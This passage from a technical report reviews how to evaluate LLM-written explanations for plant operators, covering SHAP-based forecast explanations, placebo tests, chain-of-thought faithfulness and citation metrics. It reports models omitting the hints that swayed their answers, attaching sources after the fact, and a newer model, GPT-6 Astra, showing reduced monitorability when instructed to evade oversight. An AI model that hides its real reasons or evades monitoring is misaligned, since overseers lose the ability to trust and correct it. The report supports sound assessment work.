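Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, went beyond ratings and measured performance on tasks, although the readers were LLMs. They returned to the household electricity data and used a forecasting program to predict consumption in each of 60 weeks. Its inputs were the consumption in the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. A method called SHAP then divided each forecast among the inputs:

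forecast = baseline + the sum of the inputs' contributions

For one week in November 2009, the baseline was 177.4 kWh and the forecast was 175.4 kWh. The time of year raised the forecast by 24.0 kWh, consumption six weeks earlier lowered it by 13.5 kWh, and consumption in the previous week lowered it by 11.8 kWh. The other inputs accounted for the remaining difference.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every forecast in writing. For the November week, GPT-4o wrote that the reader "can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kWh. Actual consumption was 208.2 kWh, almost 33 kWh above the forecast.

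The same two LLMs then played the role of a reader with a limited background in statistics. Lukassen and colleagues call them judges, but here the LLMs used the texts to perform tasks rather than grading them. They made 2,730 judgments across five experiments.

| Task | Judgments | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error, in four bands | 720 | 0.417 | 0.392 |
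| The same, with a placebo text as a further comparison | 600 | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| Predict whether changed inputs would raise or lower the forecast | 360 | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Study five earlier weeks, then estimate the error for the next | 330 | 0.364 | 0.405 |
| Recognise weeks with abnormal inputs | 720 | 0.300 | 0.150 |

In the first three experiments, judges who got no text still had the forecast, its inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting program's general error figures. In the fourth, only the five example weeks came with texts. The last row covers only the weeks with abnormal inputs.

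None of the first four experiments showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that good explanations can fail to be useful. Imprecise estimates weaken the evidence for this conclusion. In the fourth experiment, the odds of a correct answer were 1.86 times as high with texts as without, but the 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 4.61, which is compatible with anything from some harm to a large benefit. The researchers had also set a standard for declaring an effect practically zero, and none of the four experiments met it.

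The judges were also bad at estimating errors. Of the 60 weeks, 29 had a "medium" error of 5% to 15%, so always answering "medium" would have scored 0.483, higher than any result in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the same strategy would have scored 0.455 and again beaten the judges. The task may have been too hard, since the size of an error depends partly on what the household did in the following week, which even an excellent explanation of the forecast could not include. Predicting the effect of changed inputs was a fairer test, because the answer depended only on the forecasting program. On that test, the judges beat the best constant answer (0.467) and did slightly better with the text than without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

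The apparent loss of accuracy in the first experiment came from counting every response without a readable confidence rating as wrong. These made up 11% of responses when the text was absent and 16% when it was present. Among the remaining responses, accuracy was 47% in both cases.

### The placebo test

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives the reader no relevant reasons. If it works as well as a real one, the benefit comes from having a text, not from its content. In their second experiment, Lukassen and colleagues gave the judges a text about a different week as a placebo. Accuracy was 0.450 without text, 0.479 with the right text and 0.458 with the wrong one. Mean confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The researchers infer that text makes the judges more confident whatever its content.

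The accuracy results can't settle this. By the usual sample-size formula, a study would need roughly 9,000 independent judgments for each kind of text to reliably detect a true difference as small as the one between 0.479 and 0.458. This experiment had 240 for each, and they were not independent because they all concerned the same 60 weeks.

The results for confidence are also mixed. In the first experiment, mean confidence rose from 3.33 with only the forecast and its inputs to 3.81 with the SHAP values and error figures. Adding the text raised it to 3.92, but this last increase was not statistically significant. In the placebo experiment, the increase with the right text was significant, while the increase with the wrong text narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

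The two LLMs also responded differently. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 4.00 with or without the right text. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right text but only to 3.71 with the wrong text, so for this model at least, the text's content seems to have affected confidence.

A placebo text about the wrong week could also contain general information that was true of the right one. The LLMs had received the same error figures for every week, and the published example repeats them with advice about how far to trust the forecast. A purer placebo would contain no information useful for any week.

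Studies with people suggest that an explanation's content affects performance, even when readers don't notice the difference. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that people working on chess puzzles did significantly better in tests after receiving explanations they could act on than after receiving placebo explanations. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the same line of research found that people were equally satisfied with both. Placebos affect trust less consistently. In one experiment that Shymanski and colleagues review, they increased trust when people thought the explanation came from a person, but not when they thought it came from a machine.

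### Text that hides abnormal data

The fifth experiment, which produced the most worrying result, tested out-of-distribution inputs, meaning data unlike those used to build the forecasting program. The researchers made the past consumption figures abnormally low for weeks in the cold season and abnormally high for weeks in the warm season. They then reran the forecasting program and had the LLMs explain the new forecasts. The judges had to call each week reliable or unreliable, where "unreliable" meant that the inputs looked unusual.

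The judges caught 30% of the altered weeks without the LLM-written text and 15% with it. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the LLMs rationalised the strange data by describing the SHAP values as if they made sense, which made the judges less suspicious.

Most of the fall came from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate dropped from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o had caught only 5% without the text, so its rate could fall only slightly, to 0.8%.

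The judges also raised fewer false alarms. They wrongly called 5.0% of the normal weeks unreliable without the text, and 1.7% with it. A standard measure called d′ (d-prime) separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to give one answer:

d′ = z(share of altered weeks flagged) − z(share of normal weeks flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the two judges pooled, d′ is about 1.12 without the text and 1.09 with it. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, d′ falls from about 1.41 to 1.29. The text seems mainly to have made the judges more likely to answer "reliable", and had little effect on how well they could distinguish altered weeks from normal ones.

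A sentence of unjustified reassurance could have caused that whole shift, even if the description of the SHAP values did no harm. The prompt asked the LLMs to explain how much confidence the reader could place in each forecast, but it gave them error figures from normal weeks even when the inputs were abnormal, and it did not give them the normal range of each input. Running the experiment again without the advice about trust would help to show whether the reassurance or the SHAP description caused the shift.

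Whichever explanation is correct, the text led the judges to miss more of the important cases. In the column, a flow of 140 m³/h through a fully open valve is abnormal, but an operator who reads that fouling diagnoses are usually reliable might not check that flow. Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning about unusual data, preferably shown before the explanation, so that fluent text cannot make the data seem normal.

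It is unknown how far the result applies to a control room. No people took part, and a household's weekly electricity use changes far more slowly than the pressure in a column. The LLMs are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025), and a newer model might mention the strange inputs when writing the text or notice them when reading it. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text than LLMs are, but operators know things about their own plant that neither judge knew about the household.

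### Repeating the experiment with operators

A replication should use simulated faults on equipment the participants know, and give everyone the same plant data. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, describes a condition without explanations as the usual baseline, and notes that an explanation's tone can affect how much people trust it. The explanations being compared should therefore differ in content but not in tone.

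Comparing four conditions would address the main doubts: the plant data alone, the data with a clear rationale, the same rationale with an added sentence of reassurance, and a placebo. The placebo could be a sentence such as "This recommendation follows from an analysis of current operating data", padded to the length of the real rationale. This would be safer than borrowing text from another incident, because an operator would notice at once if the text described the wrong pump.

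A further comparison could test the rationale with and without its sentence about the main alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) is a partial model for this. Its participants received a full explanation, a contrastive one (which explains why the system chose one action over another) or none, then answered questions about trust, the quality of the explanation and which kind they preferred. A study with operators should mainly measure whether they choose the right action and how long they take, and should record confidence and comprehension separately.

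*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, an online service, and assigned each to only one of five conditions. This keeps one format from influencing how people read the next, but it requires more operators than most plants could spare. Dutta's design, in which everyone sees every format in a varied order, is more practical.

For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, a study would need about 120 judgments of abnormal cases in each condition. Twenty operators could supply these by judging six such cases per condition, though the study would actually need more judgments because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The study of hidden forecasts in mining and pulp had 14 operators. With four conditions and an equal number of sound recommendations, each operator would have to judge 48 cases, which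 is too many for one session if each takes several minutes. A first study could reasonably keep only two conditions, the plant data alone and the data with a clear rationale, which would halve the number of cases per operator to 24.

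## Whether the stated rationale is the real one

An LLM writes the explanation for a diagnosis the way it writes everything else, by predicting the next words, and this doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation behind the diagnosis. But an operator who reads "Fouled condenser, because the March work order found deposits" will probably take it as a report of how the assistant reached its diagnosis.

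Many LLMs now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. A chain of thought doesn't necessarily explain how the model reached its answer, but some researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique presented it as a way to make models interpretable, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

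### How the rationale and the real cause come apart

A chain of thought can influence the answer because the LLM takes its own earlier text as input. The original prompt is also part of that input and can influence the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. In the column example, the March work order might make the LLM more likely to diagnose fouling while the reasoning discusses only the pressure and the valve.

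Another weakness of a rationale written after the diagnosis is that "fouled condenser" is already in the input. The LLM is continuing a text in which the diagnosis is settled, so any reason that commonly goes with fouling will fit.

Some omissions from a model's explanation are unavoidable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) points out that an LLM's computation is distributed across the network, so a few sentences can only summarise it selectively. Training may also discourage models from admitting some influences on their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) suggests that admitting deference to an expert may conflict with training that favours independent reasoning, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

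### When the LLM describes another program's output

If a separate fault detector raises the flag, an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME first estimates which inputs mattered to the detector, and the LLM then turns those estimates into sentences for the operator. An error in either step can give the operator a wrong explanation of why the detector raised the flag.

Bilal and colleagues note that a slight change in the input may alter an attribution-based explanation considerably, even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose the detector flags the column because the cooling-water flow has dropped, but the attribution method gives the largest weight to the valve, which moved at the same time. An LLM that writes "the alert is mainly due to the fully open valve" has described the attributions accurately but misinformed the operator. If the attributions correctly put the flow first and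 the LLM writes about fouling anyway, the error is in the LLM's text. Grading the text won't reveal this mismatch, since texts written without attributions scored almost as well as those written with them in the household-electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues.

An assessor can test each step separately. To test the attributions, the assessor restores the flow to normal in the detector's input and checks whether the flag clears, then does the same with the valve. To test the narration, the assessor leaves the detector alone and swaps the flow and valve weights in the LLM's prompt. If the text stays the same, the explanation does not reflect the weights the LLM received. The experiments on chain of thought are little help in estimating how often this happens, because the LLMs in them were explaining their own answers.

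### Changing the input

When an LLM explains its own diagnosis, the basic test needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Run the original case several times and keep the diagnoses and rationales.
2. Remove or change one input and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the altered case the same number of times.
4. If the diagnosis changed, check whether the rationale written with the influential input present gives that input as a reason.

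The repetition matters because LLMs usually choose each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. If the LLM diagnoses fouling in 18 of 20 runs with the work order and in 5 of 20 without it, the work order almost certainly made a difference. A single run with the work order and a single run without it could have shown a change, or no change, by chance.

Running the same prompt repeatedly can also help show whether the stated reasoning explains the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared runs in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The step-by-step reasoning generally stayed very similar, and only the reason given at the end changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly more when its answer changed. If an assistant produces nearly the same paragraph for "fouling" and "pump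 failure", that paragraph can't explain why it chose one over the other.

Over a set of cases, the result of the input test is an omission rate:

omission rate = cases where the changed input altered the answer but went unmentioned ÷ all cases where it altered the answer

Suppose an assessor removes the latest work order from 50 past cases and the diagnosis changes in 20. If the original rationales in 8 of those 20 cases did not mention the work order, the omission rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 30 cases because the test found no influence for the rationale to report. Such cases can easily be the majority. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of instances. An assessor should therefore report the number of changed answers along with the rate.

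### The work order and the water flow

For the column, the two inputs to vary are the March work order and the cooling-water flow. Varying them together takes four sets of runs. The assistant's answers here are invented, like the rest of the case.

| March work order | Cooling-water flow | Diagnosis the readings support | Assistant's usual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 140 m³/h | Loss of cooling water | Fouling |
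| Removed | 140 m³/h | Loss of cooling water | Loss of cooling water |
| Present | 220 m³/h | Fouling | Fouling |
| Removed | 220 m³/h | Fouling | Fouling |

The runs without the work order show that the LLM does respond to the flow, but an old maintenance record outweighs it. An assessor who restored the flow and left the work order in place would see "fouling" both times and wrongly conclude that the LLM ignores the flow. An engineer could try to reduce the old record's influence by limiting how far back the search program looks for work orders, but adding a flow reading to the prompt would not help.

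The original message cited the work order, so this case doesn't count as an omission, even though the message left out the low flow. A low omission rate means that the rationales include the inputs that changed the answer, but they may still leave out evidence against it.

Deleting the work order from the maintenance database can spoil the test, because the search program may retrieve another document in its place, and then two things will have changed. Editing the prompt directly avoids this. The pump's status signal must change with the flow to keep the altered case realistic.

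### Editing the written reasoning

An assessor can also keep the prompt the same and edit the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning did not determine it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of edit on a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 samples of reasoning for each question.

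| Edit | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Was the answer already settled? | The reasoning changed under 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions, over 60% on algebra problems |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Does the model use what it has written? | Much the same ranking of question sets |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Does extra computation alone improve the answer? | No gain in accuracy |
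| Reword the reasoning | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? | Accuracy almost unchanged |

On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, while on the algebra problems reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. A fault that an LLM can recognize from a familiar pattern, such as high pressure with an open valve, may be more like the science questions. If so, the LLM's written reasoning could have little effect on which fault it names.

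An unchanged answer does not prove that the stated reasons are false, because a model could reach an answer early and then describe its reasons accurately. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real process. Each of their four tests can rule out one way the reasoning might be unfaithful, but passing all four would not establish that it is faithful.

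### Planting a misleading cue

In this variant of the input test, the assessor adds something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model follows it without mentioning it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by placing biased material in the prompt, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them.

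Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and careful-looking chain of thought doesn't show that a model has given its real reasons.

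Young used the same six categories of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint always pointed to a wrong option. A case counted as influenced only if the model switched to that option, and an LLM judge then decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The omission rate was 30.3% across 10,276 influenced cases, excluding those from one hint that only reordered the options. The rate ranged from 10.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60.3% for Seed-1.6-Flash.

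The type of hint made a large difference, and some hints resemble material that a plant assistant might well receive:

| Hint in Young's experiment | Omission rate | Possible equivalent at a plant |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 64.5% | The assistant's own earlier diagnosis |
| An expert believes this answer | 46.1% | A shift engineer's opinion in the log |
| Labels attached to the question contain the answer | 30.1% | A fault code already entered in a work order |
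| The automatic grader expects this answer | 22.3% | None obvious |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 20.6% | None obvious |

The models were least likely to mention the hints that most resemble those they could encounter in a plant. An assessor could add "Shift engineer suspects fouling again" to the column's log and check whether the diagnosis changes to match the remark and whether the rationale mentions its influence.

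These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other LLMs, put the overall omission rate at 17.4%. For the expert's opinion, the rate was 2.7%, compared with 46.1% under the first judge. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as a mention, since reasoning can name the professor without giving the professor's view as the reason for the answer. Results also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1's omission rate was 25.2% in Young's study, far below the 61% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A published omission rate therefore can't replace testing the assistant on the plant's own kinds of input.

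Operators usually see a short final message, which may omit much more than the chain of thought does. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a closer analysis of the same runs, found that models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of influenced cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. The models were prompted to select one answer, so brevity may account for some of the gap, though control-room messages are also brief.

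*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning, using ordinary prompts rather than artificial cues planted by researchers. Some models took plainly illogical shortcuts without acknowledging them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own reasoning on 69 questions in a separate session, it flagged all 13 in which people had confirmed an illogical step, but also 40 others. Asking an assistant to check itself could therefore produce many false alarms.

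### Newer models

Young's results suggest some improvement over time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale omitted fewer hints than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B fewer than the older QwQ-32B. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a person or program reading its chain of thought was less able to detect unwanted behaviour. Astra had more control over what its reasoning contained and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical document as calling the decrease "substantial".

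The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. So it is not evidence that Astra would leave out a work order when diagnosing a column. But it does undermine the assumption that a more capable model's reasoning will be easier to follow, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. A plant that tested its assistant on one model should repeat the tests when the vendor replaces that model.

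### Informative without being complete

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer failed the hint test. They then tested these failures in other ways, such as replacing the reasoning with dots or altering the model so that it "unlearned" single steps. In some models, more than half of the failures passed one of these tests. In those cases, the reasoning had influenced the answer, or matched something the model relied on, even though it left out the hint.

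They also asked whether an omitted hint would turn up if the model had more attempts. Suppose the answer switches to the hint in n runs, and the reasoning mentions the hint in c of them. The chance that at least one of k runs picked at random mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 mentions in 20 runs, the chance of seeing at least one mention is 15% for one run and 60% for five. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's chance reached nearly 90% with 16 runs, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's data labels or in marks beside the answers, extra runs barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that some explanations omit the hint only because they are incomplete. That is plausible, but an operator dealing with rising pressure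 reads only one message, so the single-run figure is the relevant one.

The strongest evidence that incomplete reasoning can still be useful comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave models mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from stating the answer to hiding it in a puzzle.

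METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and found only three where the reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is looser than Young's, because it counts reasoning as faithful if it shows the main steps, even if the model never says it had a clue. By the stricter standard, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues. METR also used another LLM to detect clue use, giving it the question and the reasoning but not the clue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not.

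Much of an assistant's work may not be complex enough to require written steps. An LLM can connect "deposits on the tubes" with fouling without them, so the work order resembles METR's simplest clues, which models often used without saying so. Working out a heat balance from flows and temperatures is more like using METR's complex clues, and the written steps probably reveal more of the model's reasoning.

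An incomplete rationale is good enough for an operator when it contains a claim they can check at the plant. If the stated reason is that the cooling-water flow has fallen to 140 m³/h, the operator can look at the trend and start the standby pump, even if the flow had no effect on the LLM's answer.

A stated rationale is not good enough when the operator draws conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose the shift engineer has written in the log that the condenser is probably fouled, and the assistant then diagnoses fouling without mentioning the log. The operator may think that two independent opinions agree, when the assistant has only repeated the engineer's. An engineer could later look for such cases with a detector like METR's, but it would raise false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations had copied an opinion from the log, a detector with METR's accuracy would catch nearly all of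 them and wrongly flag about 38 others.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods examine the model's internal values instead of its text. They could in principle show that a work order influenced the answer when neither the reasoning nor the message mentions it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines these methods with the editing tests by corrupting single steps of the reasoning and tracking how the internal values change.

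In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) applied such a method to a small LLM, Gemma-3-1b, after adapting it to questions and answers drawn from documents on boiling water reactors. Lee compared the model before and after this adaptation to find which neurons, the network's basic computing units, had changed most in one layer. Lee then set the outputs of the top six to zero and asked the questions again.

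BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Adaptation raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant, but about nine tenths of the gain from adaptation remained. Some answers lost important detail. For example, the adapted model's answer about a station blackout included the fact that steam-driven systems are left to maintain the reactor's water level. With the neurons silenced, the answer mentioned only the loss of power and the reactor shutdown.

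Lee presents the method as a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance, but the experiment established far less. Lee does not report silencing six neurons chosen at random, so readers can't tell how much of the drop was specific to these six. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not verify facts. Above all, the model never had to give reasons for its answers, so the study did not compare a stated reason with an internal cause. Making that comparison for the column would mean finding the internal values that represent the work order, suppressing them, and seeing whether "fouling" disappears. Removing the work order from the prompt tests the same thing more easily, and also works when a vendor keeps the model's internals private.

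None of these studies tested an LLM's stated reasons on plant data. Young's models answered four-option exam questions, METR's solved mathematics problems, and Lee's answered questions about documents. A diagnosis from alarms, trends and old work orders involves many overlapping inputs, and any one of them might be enough to produce it. Removing one input at a time could therefore miss influences that would be obvious with a single planted hint. A plant that stores its assistant's prompts could start with past cases in which a later inspection found the true fault, and vary the inputs in pairs as in the column.

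## Linking each claim to its evidence

An operator facing rising pressure can open a work order and read it, but can't rerun the LLM with one input removed. An evidence link points from one claim to the reading, record or procedure meant to support it. Evaluators can test whether an assistant's evidence is transparent by checking whether each claim has a source, whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the message shows the evidence against the claim.

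The column message makes four claims, leaving aside the 80%, which concerns the assistant's own reliability.

| Claim | Linked source | What the source contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overhead pressure is rising | Pressure trend | 1.12 bar, rising 0.01 bar a minute | Yes |
| The cooling-water valve is fully open | Valve position | Fully open | Yes |
| The condenser is fouled | March work order | A crew found deposits on the tubes and cleaned them off | No |
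| Cut feed by 15% | Procedure for high pressure | An instruction to cut feed, with no amount | Partly |

The message cites a real source for each of its four claims, but on a strict count the sources support only two. The work order describes the condenser in March. The crew cleaned the tubes, so the work order, if anything, makes fouling less likely now. The procedure supports cutting feed, but not the 15% figure. The message also omits the best evidence against fouling, the cooling-water flow of 140 m³/h.

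### Real sources that don't support the claim

Software can check whether a cited work order exists by looking up its number in the maintenance database. Asking an LLM is much less reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 LLMs 100 bibliographic references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. Only one scored above 50%, by rejecting nearly every reference, including 88% of the valid ones.

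Estimates of how often LLMs invent sources vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3% to 13%. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested LLM agents on biomedical research questions, about 0.7% of 4,863 citations were fabricated. But 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claims attached to them, so checking only whether each source existed would have missed most of the bad citations. An LLM judge assessed support from titles and abstracts alone, and some of those papers may have supported the claims in their full text.

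A plant assistant that cites only documents retrieved by its search program is unlikely to invent a source. It is more likely to cite a real record about the wrong machine or period. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test for a similar problem in law, where a real judgment may come from another jurisdiction or no longer be in force. A citation passes only if the source supports the claim, applies to the place and time in question, and has the status the text gives it. At a plant, an assessor could check that the record concerns the right equipment, describes its present condition and, if it is a procedure, is the current revision. The March work order would fail this check because it concerns the right condenser but does not describe its present condition.

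Links also need to be precise. Gao, Yen and colleagues divided their source documents into 100-word passages partly because short passages are easier for people to check (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023). *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) goes further and has the LLM cite exact stretches of text. An operator with 18 minutes before a trip needs a link that opens the last hour of the pressure trend or one step of the procedure, not a 60-page manual.

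### Support and cause

A source can lead a model to make a claim even if it doesn't support that claim. In the invented test runs on the column, the March work order pushed the model towards a diagnosis of fouling, although the order does not show that the condenser is fouled today.

The reverse also happens, when an LLM already has an answer and attaches a document that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. By this definition, the link to the work order is not faithful, because the work order caused the diagnosis but doesn't support it.

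To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained by its developer to cite sources in its answers. They took short phrases that the model had backed with a citation, added them to other documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document for the same phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before. This suggests that the model often cited documents because they contained matching words. The 57% comes from one model and from phrases of only a few words, so it isn't an estimate of how often assistants in general attach sources after the fact.

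A more recent study tested whether models can report which information changed their answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models quiz questions along with an answer suggested by the user. They then removed the suggestion and asked again four times. A suggestion that the model had followed counted as influential if no more than one of the four new answers matched it, and as non-influential if at least three did. The researchers scored each model's closing statement about what it had relied on:

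balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited) ÷ 2

A model that credits every suggestion, or none, scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and left 77% of the others uncredited, which gives it 0.66, the highest score of the eleven models. Nine of the models credited 31% or fewer of the influential suggestions.

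Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own responses, after correcting each closing statement to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 on new questions. Nobody has reported trying this with plant data, but it might let an assistant add, "I would not have diagnosed fouling without the March work order." The operator would then know which document to open first.

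### Splitting an answer into claims and scoring it

To score a whole answer, an assessor first splits it into claims. Many researchers split by sentence because it is simple, but Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) acknowledge in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that a sentence can contain several claims. The column message, for example, puts the diagnosis and the action in one sentence. Splitting more finely also changes the score. If "cut feed" and "by 15%" are separate claims, the sources support three of five claims instead of two of four. Scores from two assistants are comparable only if the assessors used the same rule, such as counting anything an operator could check separately as one claim.

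Some claims can be derived from several records together but don't appear in any one of them. For example, "eighteen minutes to the trip" follows from the current pressure, its rate of rise and the trip limit. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a test of financial analysis, instructs its LLM judge to accept a citation as correct if the claim can be derived from the source, and the same rule suits plant data.

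The assessor can then calculate three measures:

citation recall = claims that their linked sources fully support ÷ claims that need support

citation precision = links that support their claim ÷ all links

unsupported claim rate = claims that the available evidence does not support ÷ all claims

All three measures are 50% for the column message, but changes to the message affect them differently. Removing the link to the work order while keeping the fouling claim raises precision to two out of three and leaves the other measures unchanged. If the link to the pressure trend is removed instead, recall falls to one in four, but the unsupported claim rate stays at 50% because the plant's data still show that the pressure is rising. Adding ten irrelevant documents would reduce only precision, but it would also waste the operator's time.

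In April 2023, Liu and colleagues defined citation recall and precision for search engines that write their own answers. People checked four such products' answers to 1,450 varied queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that seemed more helpful often had less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because some products copied text from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

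A month later, Gao and colleagues automated the scoring in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the human checkers with a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A sentence scores 1 for recall if its cited passages together imply it, and 0 otherwise. A citation scores 1 for precision if the sentence has full support and the cited passage either implies the sentence by itself or is needed for the other passages to imply it. On one set of everyday questions, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. Those models are now far out of date, but later evaluations still use versions of the two measures.

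The largest recent evaluations come from TREC, a programme of search-technology tests backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its assessors judge whether the first source cited in each sentence supports it fully, partially or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 systems. When people graded 6,742 sentences without seeing an LLM's grades, they found full support for 41% and none for 35%. Checking only the first source saves labour but misses errors in later citations.

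TREC gives half a point for partial support. The column message would then score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 62.5%, for both precision and recall. Half a point seems generous for the feed cut, because an operator has to enter an amount and the amount is the unsupported part.

A low citation score can mean that the assistant cites badly or that its answer is wrong. *Citation Failure* (2025) separates the two by scoring citations only for questions that the model answered correctly. That makes sense for a developer trying to improve citations, but a plant should also score the incorrect diagnoses, because that is when an operator most needs to notice missing support.

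### Evidence that the message leaves out

Suppose the assistant rewrote its message so that every statement was true:

> Overhead pressure is rising. The cooling-water valve is fully open. A crew cleaned deposits from the condenser tubes in March. The procedure for high pressure calls for a feed cut.

With the same four links, citation recall and precision are both 100%, and the unsupported claim rate is zero. The message still hints at fouling and omits the water flow. All three formulas count only the claims the message makes and the links it gives, so omitting a reading doesn't affect them. An assistant could even raise its score by saying less. Gao and colleagues showed this with a system that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited it. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but it left out much of the answer.

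Detecting omissions requires a list of the facts a message should include, compiled independently of the message. At TREC 2025, assessors scored completeness separately from support (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). LLMs extracted short facts from the relevant documents and marked some as vital, and human assessors edited some of the lists. The completeness score was the share of vital facts that an answer fully included. The legal proposal similarly has an assessor compare the answer with a prepared set of the claims that matter.

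For the column, an engineer might list three decisive readings: the pressure, the valve position and the cooling-water flow.

evidence coverage = decisive readings shown ÷ decisive readings on the list

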